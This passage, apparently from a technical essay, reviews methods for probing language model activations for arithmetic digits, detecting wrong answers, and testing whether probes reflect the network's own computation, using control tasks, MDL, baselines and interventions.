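The regression had 560 training examples in 2,304 dimensions, so it could fit its training digits perfectly whatever the activations contained. If the digit lay exactly along one direction and the activations varied equally in all the others, the shortest weight vector that fits the training data would recover only about 24% (560/2,304) of the true one. The readings would cluster around 5.5, and only about 16% would round to the right digit.

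That example is too pessimistic, because the softmax probe would also have failed under those conditions. The digit must therefore lie along directions with more variation than most. But the example shows why too little data can hurt regression more than the other probes. Shrinking a regression's weights moves its readings towards the average digit, whereas shrinking all the scores of a softmax probe by the same factor doesn't change which is highest, and shrinking both coordinates of a circular probe by the same factor doesn't change the angle.

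The penalty may also be at fault. Sun and colleagues took λ = 0.1 from Zhu and colleagues, who had chosen it for predicting log₂ of much larger numbers in other models, with 7,200 training examples. It could be too weak or too strong here. If the loss sums the squared errors, λ = 0.1 barely shrinks the probe's weight along a direction with a standard deviation of 1. If the loss averages them, the same λ is 560 times stronger, and it shrinks the probe's weight along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 9% of what it would be without the penalty.

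Exact accuracy after rounding can understate how well a regression tracks a digit. On eight equally common digits, a regression with an R² of 0.80 and normally distributed errors gives the exact digit only 37% of the time. Sun and colleagues report exact accuracy but not R², so the regression's readings may have roughly tracked the digits. Rounding can't fully explain the regression's low accuracy, though, because the circular probe's reading must also fall within half a unit of the digit.

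### An experiment to separate the explanations

The first check, which needs no new data, is to average the existing regression's readings for each true digit. The averages would show whether the readings follow the pattern expected from digits arranged on a circle or the one expected from shrunken weights.

| True digit | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, well-fitted regression | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
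| Line, only 24% of the weight recovered | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.4 |

If the digits lie on a circle, the probe's average readings reverse direction at both ends of the range, so 7 and 9 get the same average reading. If the probe's weights are shrunken, the average readings rise steadily with the digit, but too slowly.

A fuller test would fit two ridge regressions to the same activations, with the same examples and method of choosing λ. One would predict the digit, and the other would predict its cosine and sine. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) used a design for the second kind of regression that would also work for the hundreds digit. It generated 12,000 additions, used three quarters of them for training, and fitted ridge regressions to the activations at the end of "a+b=" to predict the cosines and sines of remainders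 modulo 2, 5, 10 and 100.

With all ten digits on a circle, a well-fitted digit regression would be right 10% of the time without noise. With the noise assumed earlier, it would be right about 26% of the time, because noise pushes some near misses onto the right digit. If the cosine and sine regression succeeds with 9,000 examples and a tuned λ while the digit regression stays in that range, the circular layout explains the failure. If the digit regression improves sharply, the original failure came from too little data or a poor penalty, and changing each separately would show which. A high R² with low exact accuracy would suggest that rounding caused the errors. The sample should include sums below 200 from smaller operands, so that all ten digits occur and the test can show whether the circle closes.

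### Did the probes do the addition themselves?

A probe could find the true digit by reading the operands from the activation and adding them itself. This is especially easy for the hundreds digit, which depends only on which hundred the sum a + b falls in. If the activation holds both operands as magnitudes, even a softmax probe with no hidden layer can add them and place its boundaries at 200, 300 and so on.

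To test this, Sun and colleagues trained MLP probes to read the operands from layer 5 activations, again at the equals sign. The table shows the accuracy for each digit.

| Operand | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.0% | 88.3% | 95.0% |
| Second | 98.3% | 99.6% | 100% |

The operands were readable early, but probes could predict the true sum's hundreds digit accurately only in much later layers. If the errors in the table were independent, all six operand digits would be right in 78% of cases, so a probe that had learned to add could have reached about that accuracy at layer 5. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes weren't simply doing the arithmetic. They suggest that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the answer rather than read a finished one.

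The check shows that the MLP probe didn't learn addition from 560 examples at layer 5, but the later probes may still have computed part of the sum themselves. Learning to add takes more data than learning to read a digit. There are 36 pairs of leading digits, so each pair has about 16 training examples, and the probe must also learn when a carry occurs. A probe that learned only to add the leading digits would be right for 57% of random additions, because the other 43% have a carry into the hundreds.

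The later layers may also make the sum easier for a probe to compute. If the network has added the leading digits but not yet worked out the carry, a probe might learn that last step from 560 examples. The network could also have moved the operands into stronger directions without adding them. To rule that out, the researchers would have had to read the operands from the late layers too, with both linear and MLP probes. Training the layer-5 probe on several thousand additions would also have tested more strictly whether it can learn to add.

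*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) proposes a baseline that would help here. It trains the same linear probe on a plain list of the input digits, with one entry for each possible digit in each position, and measures how much better the probe does on the activations. Merin's probes read both operands with 96% to 100% accuracy in bare additions, so the concern is realistic. For the hundreds digit, the baseline could reach 100% with enough data, since a linear probe can add the listed digits, so the comparison would be informative only with a small training set, such as the same 560 additions.

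This objection applies less to the probe for the model's output. A probe that added the operands correctly would match the model's digit in only about half of the cases, far below 92%. The output probe must therefore have learned something specific to the model's calculation, or at least to the kinds of sum that the model gets wrong.

### Detecting wrong answers

If probes can read both the true digit and the model's digit, a mismatch between the two digits should reveal an error. Sun and colleagues tried this with pairs of softmax, MLP and circular probes. They also trained a single MLP to classify answers as right or wrong, and a detector that applies the logistic function to the difference between two jointly trained angles.

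Most of the detectors exceeded 90% accuracy in the later layers, compared with 50% for guessing. The best reached 94.6% with no solved examples in the prompt, 95.8% with one and 95.4% with two. These are the highest scores among several designs, so they are probably slightly optimistic.

The jointly trained circular detector probably doesn't compare two digits. Its output rises steadily with the difference between its two angles, so it can't classify equal angles as correct and also classify both too-high and too-low answers as wrong. For the detector to work well, the angles must encode something else that separates right from wrong answers.

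The detectors may also be detecting difficult sums rather than errors. The wrong answers presumably come mostly from hard additions, while the right answers are randomly sampled from a model that is right 99% of the time, so most should come from easy ones. In Wen and colleagues' data, errors cluster where the lower digits bring the carry close to a threshold. A detector that picked out such sums would score well here without any information about the model's answer. Comparing right and wrong answers on sums of similar difficulty would test this.

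In ordinary use, the detectors would raise many false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 95% of errors and correctly passes 95% of right answers. In 10,000 random additions with an error rate of 1.04%, it would flag 99 of the 104 errors but also 495 correct answers, so only one flag in six would be a real error.

A hidden layer seems to add little for error detection, too. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tried to identify wrong solutions to mathematics problems from activations in Qwen2.5-3B. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.955 and an MLP 0.944, on only 100 solutions. The paper describes the signal as diagnostic rather than causal, so a detector's success doesn't imply that the model uses it to correct itself.

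Sun and colleagues repeated the probing and detection experiments on Phi-3, a model from Microsoft with 3.8 billion parameters. The softmax, MLP and circular probes again exceeded 90% in the last layers, as did the error detectors. Results in Gemma were also similar when the researchers mixed additions with subtractions and when they used operands from 100 to 99,999.

### From plain sums to word problems

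The next experiments used addition-only word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. Sun and colleagues filled in new three-digit numbers and asked Gemma to write each step as an equation. They took one step from each of the 685 responses and again read the activation at the equals sign.

Probes trained on these steps gave results similar to those for plain additions. The softmax and MLP probes read the model's digit with about 92% accuracy, and the regression failed again. The circular probe reached only about 85%, so the digits may not lie as neatly on one circle in this setting. The probes for the true digit and the error detectors were both between 80% and 90% accurate.

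The way the researchers chose the steps may have made detection easier. From each response, they took the first wrong equation, or the first equation if all were right. The wrong equations could come later in the response, so a detector trained on these steps could learn that later steps are more often wrong.

Detectors trained only on plain additions can't have learned that shortcut, yet they reached about 85% on the word problems without further training. This is good evidence that the activations at the equals sign are similar in the two settings. The shortcut could still have helped indirectly if later steps have larger running totals and the detectors respond to the size of the numbers.

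In a harder test, Gemma reasoned freely in numbered steps. Sun and colleagues trained the probes on plain additions with operands of three to five digits, and read the activation just before the first digit of each intermediate result. The table gives each probe's accuracy at its best layer.

| Probe | True digit | Model's digit |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| Softmax | 64.1% | 87.0% |
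| MLP | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| Circular | 49.3% | 66.3% |

The softmax and MLP probes remained close, and each did better on one label. The circular probe did much worse than both, so the two ten-score probes must use information outside the single plane that the circular probe reads. Both ten-score probes transferred much better for the model's digit than for the true digit, a difference that hardly appeared on plain additions.

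The regression did worse than guessing. With nine possible first digits, some constant answer would be right at least 11% of the time. Most readings must therefore have been far from the true digit, and perhaps outside the range 1 to 9. A difference in average activation between plain sums and free text, which shifts every reading by the same amount, is a likelier cause than a circular representation of the digits, because a well-fitted regression on a circle wouldn't do this badly. An ill-fitted regression with large weights would be especially sensitive to such a shift.

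The error detectors also lost accuracy in free text. The best, a single MLP, reached 72%, and the pair of circular probes reached 61%.

### Asking the model to try again

Sun and colleagues also used the MLP detector at layer 25 to trigger corrections in the word problems with written equations. When it flagged a step, they added a short message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had Gemma redo the equation. The detector flagged 200 of the 685 steps, and 178 of those flagged were wrong. If about half of all the steps were wrong, it missed nearly half of the errors.

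The two most successful messages each corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%), and the others corrected between 11 and 18. Four of the five messages left all 22 correct steps unchanged. The fifth, which told the model that the step was definitely wrong, made one wrong. With only 22 correct steps, preserving all of them is still compatible with a true preservation rate of 85%.

Wen and colleagues found that the method lowered accuracy on longer additions of three numbers. They asked the model to redo a digit whenever an MLP probe for the true digit gave a different digit. For comparison, they also replaced the model's digit with the probe's. The table gives the share of correct digits.

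| Model | Unchanged | Asked to redo | Probe's digit used | Errors corrected by redoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86.3% | 79.9% | 89.1% | 0.08% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.9% | 71.4% | 85.0% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.3% | 88.1% | 95.5% | 8.4% |

The drop for Qwen3-4B is puzzling because Wen and colleagues also report that 99.98% of its correct digits stayed the same. The new message may have caused errors in later digits, or the two figures may cover different cases. In all three models, using the probe's digit directly worked better than prompting the model to try again. The message only flags a possible error, while the probe also supplies a replacement digit.

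## What a correct reading shows about the network

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, probes found the correct hundreds digit even for sums that Gemma got wrong. Such a result could support three claims. The number may be recoverable, meaning the activation determines it. The network may have made the number easy to recover, so that a simple probe can learn to read it from limited data. Or the network may use the number, so that changing it inside the activation changes the output. A probe's accuracy is mainly evidence about ease of recovery.

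### Recoverable by an unlimited reader

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an estimate of mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where T is the target and R the activation. H(T) is the uncertainty about the target in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left for someone who has the activation. If the eight hundreds digits in Sun and colleagues' data are equally common, H(T) is 3 bits.

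Computing on data can't add information about anything else, a result known as the data-processing inequality. The activation is computed from the prompt, so it can't contain more information about the sum than "327+471=" already does. If every prompt also produces a different activation, it can't contain less, because a reader with unlimited computing power could work backwards from the activation to the prompt. The prompt determines the answer, 798, so the activation then carries all 3 bits about the hundreds digit, whether or not the network has computed the sum.

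Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different inputs give different activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for the last token's activation in standard left-to-right transformers with smooth activation functions. If the initial weights are random, two different prompts give the same activation with probability zero, and training by gradient descent doesn't change this. They also made billions of comparisons in six language models and found no two prompts with the same activation.

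The theorem also covers untrained networks. A network with random weights can't add, but its activation at the equals sign still identifies the sum. This is therefore not evidence that a network has learned arithmetic, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone can recover the sum in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues' reconstruction algorithm needs the activations at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last position's activation alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also identifies efficient computation as the difficulty.

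Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe, however complex it is, because it gives the tightest bound on the information in the activation. A probe's held-out cross-entropy can't be lower on average than H(T | R), so a loss of 0.5 bits per digit would show that the activation carries at least 2.5 of the 3 bits. On their account, a probe that reads the sum is no different from one that has learned to calculate it.

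Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show how far such estimates can be from the true amount of information. They estimated how much information BERT's activations and fixed word vectors each contain about parts of speech. They argue that BERT's activations must contain at least as much as the word vectors, because the activations determine the word. But the estimate for BERT was lower in six of eleven languages, by up to 0.13 bits. They attribute this to limited training data, and recommend that researchers study how easily a probe can extract information instead of how much there is.

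### Easy for a particular kind of reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed a measure of this kind shortly before. They restrict the reader to a family V of predictors and define the usable information as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest cross-entropy any predictor in the family can reach when given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest any of them can reach without X.

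Their main example is encryption. An encrypted message determines the original, so the two have the same mutual information with whatever the message is about. A reader who can't break the code gets almost nothing from the encrypted version, so decrypting it creates usable information. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing adds no new information but can make existing information more usable.

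Each of the three probes defines its own family of predictors. For linear regression, Xu and colleagues show that usable information is R² multiplied by the variance of the target. For a softmax probe, it is the reduction in cross-entropy. If the activation represents the ten digits as points on one noise-free circle, a softmax probe can extract all 3.32 bits, while a linear regression can explain only 63% of the variance. The digit's accessibility is therefore defined only relative to a particular probe.

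If the same kind of probe reads a number more accurately at layer 20 than at layer 5, and training was equally good at both, the layers in between have made the number more accessible to that kind of probe. Linear probes are a natural choice for this comparison because the next layer's units start by taking linear combinations of the activation. But a sum can also become more accessible because its operands have, even if the network never adds them.

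### What a probe can add up by itself

If an activation stores two operands, a and b, as x = a u + b v, where u and v are perpendicular unit directions, a regression probe with weights w = u + v outputs their sum even though the network has not added them. For a = 327 and b = 471, the probe outputs 798. From the same activation, the weights u − v give −144, and 3u + 2v gives 1,923.

If a probe can predict a + b from a network's activations, a researcher can train the same kind of probe to predict a − b or 3a + 2b as a check. If it predicts these as well as it predicts a + b, its success on a + b is no evidence that the network has computed the sum in particular.

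Even a high R² for a product may require no multiplication. If a and b are independent, with the same mean μ and variance σ², the best linear fit to ab is μa + μb − μ², and its R² is

2μ² / (2μ² + σ²)

If an activation stores two operands but not their product, a linear regression can still predict the product with an R² of 0.83 when the operands are drawn uniformly from 0 to 9, and 0.90 when they are drawn from 100 to 999. If the activation stores the operands' logarithms instead, a regression can predict the logarithm of the product perfectly, because log ab = log a + log b. It can also approximate the logarithm of a sum. For 327 + 471 = 798, averaging the operands' base-2 logarithms and adding 1 gives the logarithm of 785, which is only 1.6% below 798. Zhu and colleagues' regression on the logarithm of the model's answer could therefore have got much of its accuracy from the operands.

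The probes differ more when the target is a digit of the sum. The table gives the best accuracy each probe can reach when the activation stores two digits, a and b, as exact magnitudes and the network has not combined them. All 100 pairs are assumed to be equally common.

| Target | Regression, rounded | Softmax | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carry (1 if a + b is at least 10) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
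| Units digit of a + b | 10% | 75% | 100% |

For the carry, the best linear fit is 0.1(a + b) − 0.45. It is 0.45 when the sum is 9 and 0.55 when the sum is 10, so rounding always gives the right answer. For the units digit, the best linear fit is 4.5 everywhere, because the sum's units digit is equally likely to be any of the ten whatever a is, and the same is true for b. An MLP probe for the units digit needs only three hidden units, one to compute a + b and two to subtract 10 when the sum reaches 10.

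The softmax probe's limit of 75% applies to every layout in which one part of the activation depends only on a, another depends only on b, and the activation is their sum. For example, let a be 2 or 7 and let b be 1 or 6. The sums 2 + 1 and 7 + 6 end in 3, while 2 + 6 and 7 + 1 end in 8. Write D(a, b) for the probe's score for 3 minus its score for 8. Since the scores are linear in the activation,

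D(2, 1) + D(7, 6) = D(2, 6) + D(7, 1)

To get all four sums right, the probe would need the left side to be positive and the right side to be negative, so it must get at least one wrong. The 100 pairs of digits divide into 25 groups like this one, so the probe can be right on at most 75 pairs. With magnitudes, it reaches this limit by answering correctly for sums from 4 to 13.

If a softmax probe reads the units digit of a sum with more than 75% accuracy on evenly distributed operands, the network must already have combined the operands nonlinearly. Yan's softmax probes for single digits typically peaked at about 95% accuracy in Llama 3 8B. If that holds for the units digit, the probe can't have computed the digit entirely by itself. An MLP probe could reach the same score by combining the operands itself.

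A network can combine the operands without adding them. A layer of ReLU units with random weights mixes its inputs nonlinearly, and with enough units a softmax probe could read the digit from the layer's outputs. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network would test for this.

The hundreds digit has no such limit, so for that digit a researcher needs checks like Sun and colleagues' early-layer test.

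### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn without relying on information from the network. They trained probes to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each English word, using activations from the first layer of ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

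Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Softmax, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with dropout of 0.4 | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

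The large MLP beat the softmax probe by only 0.1 points on real tags, and it learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on real tags. Weight decay and smaller training sets also raised it in some settings, but dropout did not help.

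In a control task for additions, the random labels have to depend on something that recurs between training and test. If each addition gets its own random digit, the probe cannot have learned the labels of the test additions, so all probes score at chance and selectivity is just accuracy minus a constant. Sun and colleagues' data have 36 possible pairs of leading digits. Assigning a random digit to each pair would show how easily a probe can learn an arbitrary table over the two operands, which is close to what it would have to learn to do the addition itself.

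*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Early positions work more often than late ones, so a probe could beat chance just by identifying the position. One control gives all activations at the same position a single random label, which a probe can predict only by identifying the position. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, so a probe can learn only each position's success rate.

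Pimentel and colleagues object that the best possible solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes by selectivity favours those that memorise badly. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language involves a lot of it. Their argument is weaker for addition, because we would learn little about how a network adds from a probe that has memorised its training sums.

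Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, raise a different objection, that accuracy on random tags depends on the network as well as the probe. They ran the control task on GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, and on a copy with random weights. An MLP probe's accuracy on random tags was 69.6% on GPT-2 and 45.7% on the copy, while logistic regression's was 48.8% and 35.8%. The control score therefore also depends on how easily the activations reveal which word is present.

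Selectivity is hard to compare across layers because memorisation may be easier from some layers than from others. In Hewitt and Liang's study, the softmax probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. If so, the probe may be more selective on the second layer only because memorisation is harder there, rather than because that layer represents parts of speech better.

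Li and colleagues also found that selectivity and a comparison with random weights can rank methods differently. Their own method trains a prefix for the language model's input instead of a separate probe. Its selectivity was 19.8, lower than the MLP's 24.4 and logistic regression's 40.8. But on the network with random weights, it predicted real tags with only 13.1% accuracy, barely better than always choosing the most common tag. The MLP reached 47.9% and logistic regression 38.8%. The results for these two probes are not strictly comparable, because the MLP read a mixture of all layers and logistic regression read only the last.

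*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the choice between them can matter in practice, so reporting both is safer.

### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. Suppose that Alice has the activations and the labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice sends the first batch of labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that batch, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next batch in fewer bits. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue. The total length is

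t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where t₁ is the size of the first batch and K is the number of possible values. The sum runs over all later examples, with probabilities from the probe that was current when Alice sent each one.

As an invented example, take 560 additions with eight possible digits, and two probes that end up equally good.

| Batch | Bits per digit, fast learner | Bits per digit, slow learner |
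|---|---|---|
| First 70 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Next 70 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Next 140 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Last 280 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 686 bits | 882 bits |

Sending the digits without a probe would take 1,680 bits. The code length summarises the whole learning curve, so it can distinguish probes or layers with the same final accuracy. Adding it would help the comparison of softmax and MLP probes on three-digit sums, where both reached about 92% accuracy.

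Voita and Titov tested the method on Hewitt and Liang's two tasks, using an MLP with two hidden layers. At ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the code took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. At the layer below, which encodes each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the code was still much shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits against 302). A second version of the method, which also counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave similar results. The conclusions held for ten probe sizes, whereas selectivity depends heavily on probe size.

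A short code still doesn't show that the network did the calculation, because a regression needs very few examples to learn the sum of two operands if the activation stores them as clean magnitudes.

### Baselines that use only the input

Another way to judge a probe is to compare it with one trained on the network's input instead of its activations. Barenholtz did this for the years in which historical figures died. The baseline averaged the static word vectors of the words in each person's name. A static word vector is fixed for each word and based on the words that tend to occur near it. Ridge regression on these averages had an R² between 0.42 and 0.57 across three sets of word vectors, compared with 0.70 on activations from Pythia-2.8B and 0.78 on those from Llama-2-7B.

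Some of the remaining gap came from ambiguous names. Barenholtz therefore tried static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which identify the person. They reached 0.80, against 0.82 for Llama-2-7B on the same people, a difference within the margin of error. This baseline has an unfair advantage, because the language model has to work out who the person is from the name. But it shows that a regression can predict the year about as well from word associations alone.

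The high R² values are also weak evidence of precision. A predictor given only the correct century would have an R² that rounds to 1.00, because the data span nearly 2,800 years. Within a century, the correlation between predicted and true years was at most 0.14 for every representation. The century can account for the high scores here, as the number of digits could in Zhu and colleagues' additions.

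Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, used several controls for a rounded regression. They trained small transformers on strings made from four symbols, a, b and their inverses, in which each symbol updates a running state. They then fitted a ridge regression to predict how many times a had occurred before position 64 from one transformer's activation at that position after the first layer. They fitted it on 2,048 strings, tested it on 2,048 new ones, and report results for the test strings with b at position 64.

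| Input to the regression | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Activation after the first layer | 100% |
| Embedding of the current symbol | 9.6% |
| Activation, with counts shuffled during training | 10.2% |
| True net counts of a and b, plus the current symbol | 19.6% |

The number of a's in 63 random symbols has a standard deviation of 3.4, so always answering 16 would be right about 12% of the time. The probes trained on the embedding and on shuffled counts therefore did no better than guessing, which rules out the current symbol and overfitting as explanations for the correct readings.

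The last control tests whether the probe could infer the count from the running state. That state includes the net count, the number of a's minus the number of inverse a's. In random strings, the net count explains two thirds of the variance in the number of a's (measured R² = 0.669). With normally distributed errors, a predictor with that R² would get the exact count about 20% of the time, which matches the table. The activation must therefore contain more information about the count than a linear function of the net counts provides.

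None of the controls ran the regression on the complete string, though. A count is a sum over symbols, so a regression on all 63 symbols would recover it exactly. The result shows that the first layer gathers information about earlier symbols in a single vector. Attention that averages over earlier positions could do that, perhaps even in an untrained network.

### What each probe offers for an intervention

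To find out whether a network uses a number, a researcher has to change the number encoded in the activation and measure the effect on the output. The probes differ in how useful they are for working out how to make that change.

A linear regression probe gives a single direction for editing the activation, its weight vector w. The smallest change that raises the probe's reading by exactly δ is adding δw/‖w‖² to the activation. Zhu and colleagues could make a model's answers larger this way but could not set them to a chosen number. The circular probe that Levy and Geva used gives a plane, in which a researcher can rotate a digit's representation to a new angle.

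To change a softmax probe's reading from j to k, a researcher moves the activation along wₖ − wⱼ, which raises the score of k relative to j. A third value may have the highest score along the way. For example, with the rounding scores kt − k²/2, the scores of 3 and 7 are equal at t = 5, but the probe outputs 5 there. It outputs 7 only after t passes 6.5.

An MLP probe has no fixed direction. The gradient of the difference between two scores is

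∇ₓ(sₖ − sⱼ) = W₁ D(x) (W₂,ₖ − W₂,ⱼ)

where W₂,ₖ is the column of W₂ that belongs to k, and D(x) keeps the hidden units that are active at x and removes the others. The direction therefore changes whenever a unit switches on or off. In the nineteen-unit probe for the units digit, moving up the number line raises the reading at 37 with a slope of 1. Between 39 and 40 the slope is −9, so the same move lowers the reading. A researcher can follow the gradient in small steps, but may arrive at an activation that the network would never produce. The probe's answer would then have changed without any corresponding change in what the network reads.

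Even a linear probe's weights can be a poor direction for an intervention. Suppose the activation for two unrelated quantities n and m is (n + m, m). To read n, the probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so w = (1, −1). But when n increases by 1, the activation moves by (1, 0). Adding ½(1, −1) also raises the reading of n by 1, but it lowers m by ½.

For this reason, Zhang and Li fitted a separate regression to predict the activation from the net count of a and other known quantities, and used the count's coefficient as the direction to add. In their task, b adds the current net count of a to a third running total, and the inverse of b subtracts it. Moving the activation along the fitted direction raised the predicted total at a b and lowered it at an inverse b, as it should if the model uses the count. They don't claim that the change affected only the count.

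A component that a probe can read may have almost no effect on the output by itself. In a further test, Zhang and Li copied activations from one string to another with a different net count. When they copied the full vectors through which the third layer's attention reads a position, the predicted total moved by 64% to 91% of the expected amount in three models. When they copied only the component that a linear probe used to read the change in the total, the prediction moved by about 0.02% or less. The full vectors also contain other information, so their effect does not prove that the model uses the count.

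### Removing what the probe found

Researchers often remove a probe's direction to test whether a network needs the information. With ŵ as the direction scaled to length 1, the activation h becomes

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

A large drop in the network's accuracy then counts as evidence that the network needs the information, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because the information is still in the activations. Jiang removed probe directions from small transformers and recurrent networks that tracked properties such as whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A new probe, trained on the altered activations, recovered the original accuracy in every case. In one case, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the removal and 0.988 after it.

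Jiang explains this with an activation that holds the same value y twice, as (y, y). If the probe reads the first coordinate, removing that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. If the network also reads the first coordinate, its output gets worse even though y is still available. If the network reads the second, its output doesn't change, even though it needs y.

Refitting the same kind of probe after removing its direction can also miss information that remains. If ten digits lie on one noise-free circle and the regression probe's direction is removed, the remaining coordinate is cos(36°k + 18°). This has no linear correlation with the digit k, so a new regression fails completely. But the coordinate has five distinct values, one for each pair of digits that add up to 9, so a softmax probe can still narrow the digit down to two and be right half the time.

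A more thorough test is to remove a direction, refit the probe, remove the new direction, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance. Deleting dozens of directions can harm a network whatever they contain, so Jiang compared the damage with that from removing random subspaces of the same size. For odd-or-even counts and sequences of permutations, the networks had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when a single direction was removed. Removing the larger subspaces eliminated between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network. Removing random subspaces eliminated at most 3.9%.

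The method is harder to apply in wider networks. In pretrained models with 768-entry activations, Jiang removed up to 256 directions, but linear probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. The method also removes only what linear probes can read. In one training run of Mamba, a type of recurrent network, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4% on a yes-or-no target, but the network still solved the task equally well. The network may have read the information nonlinearly, or may not have needed it at that layer.
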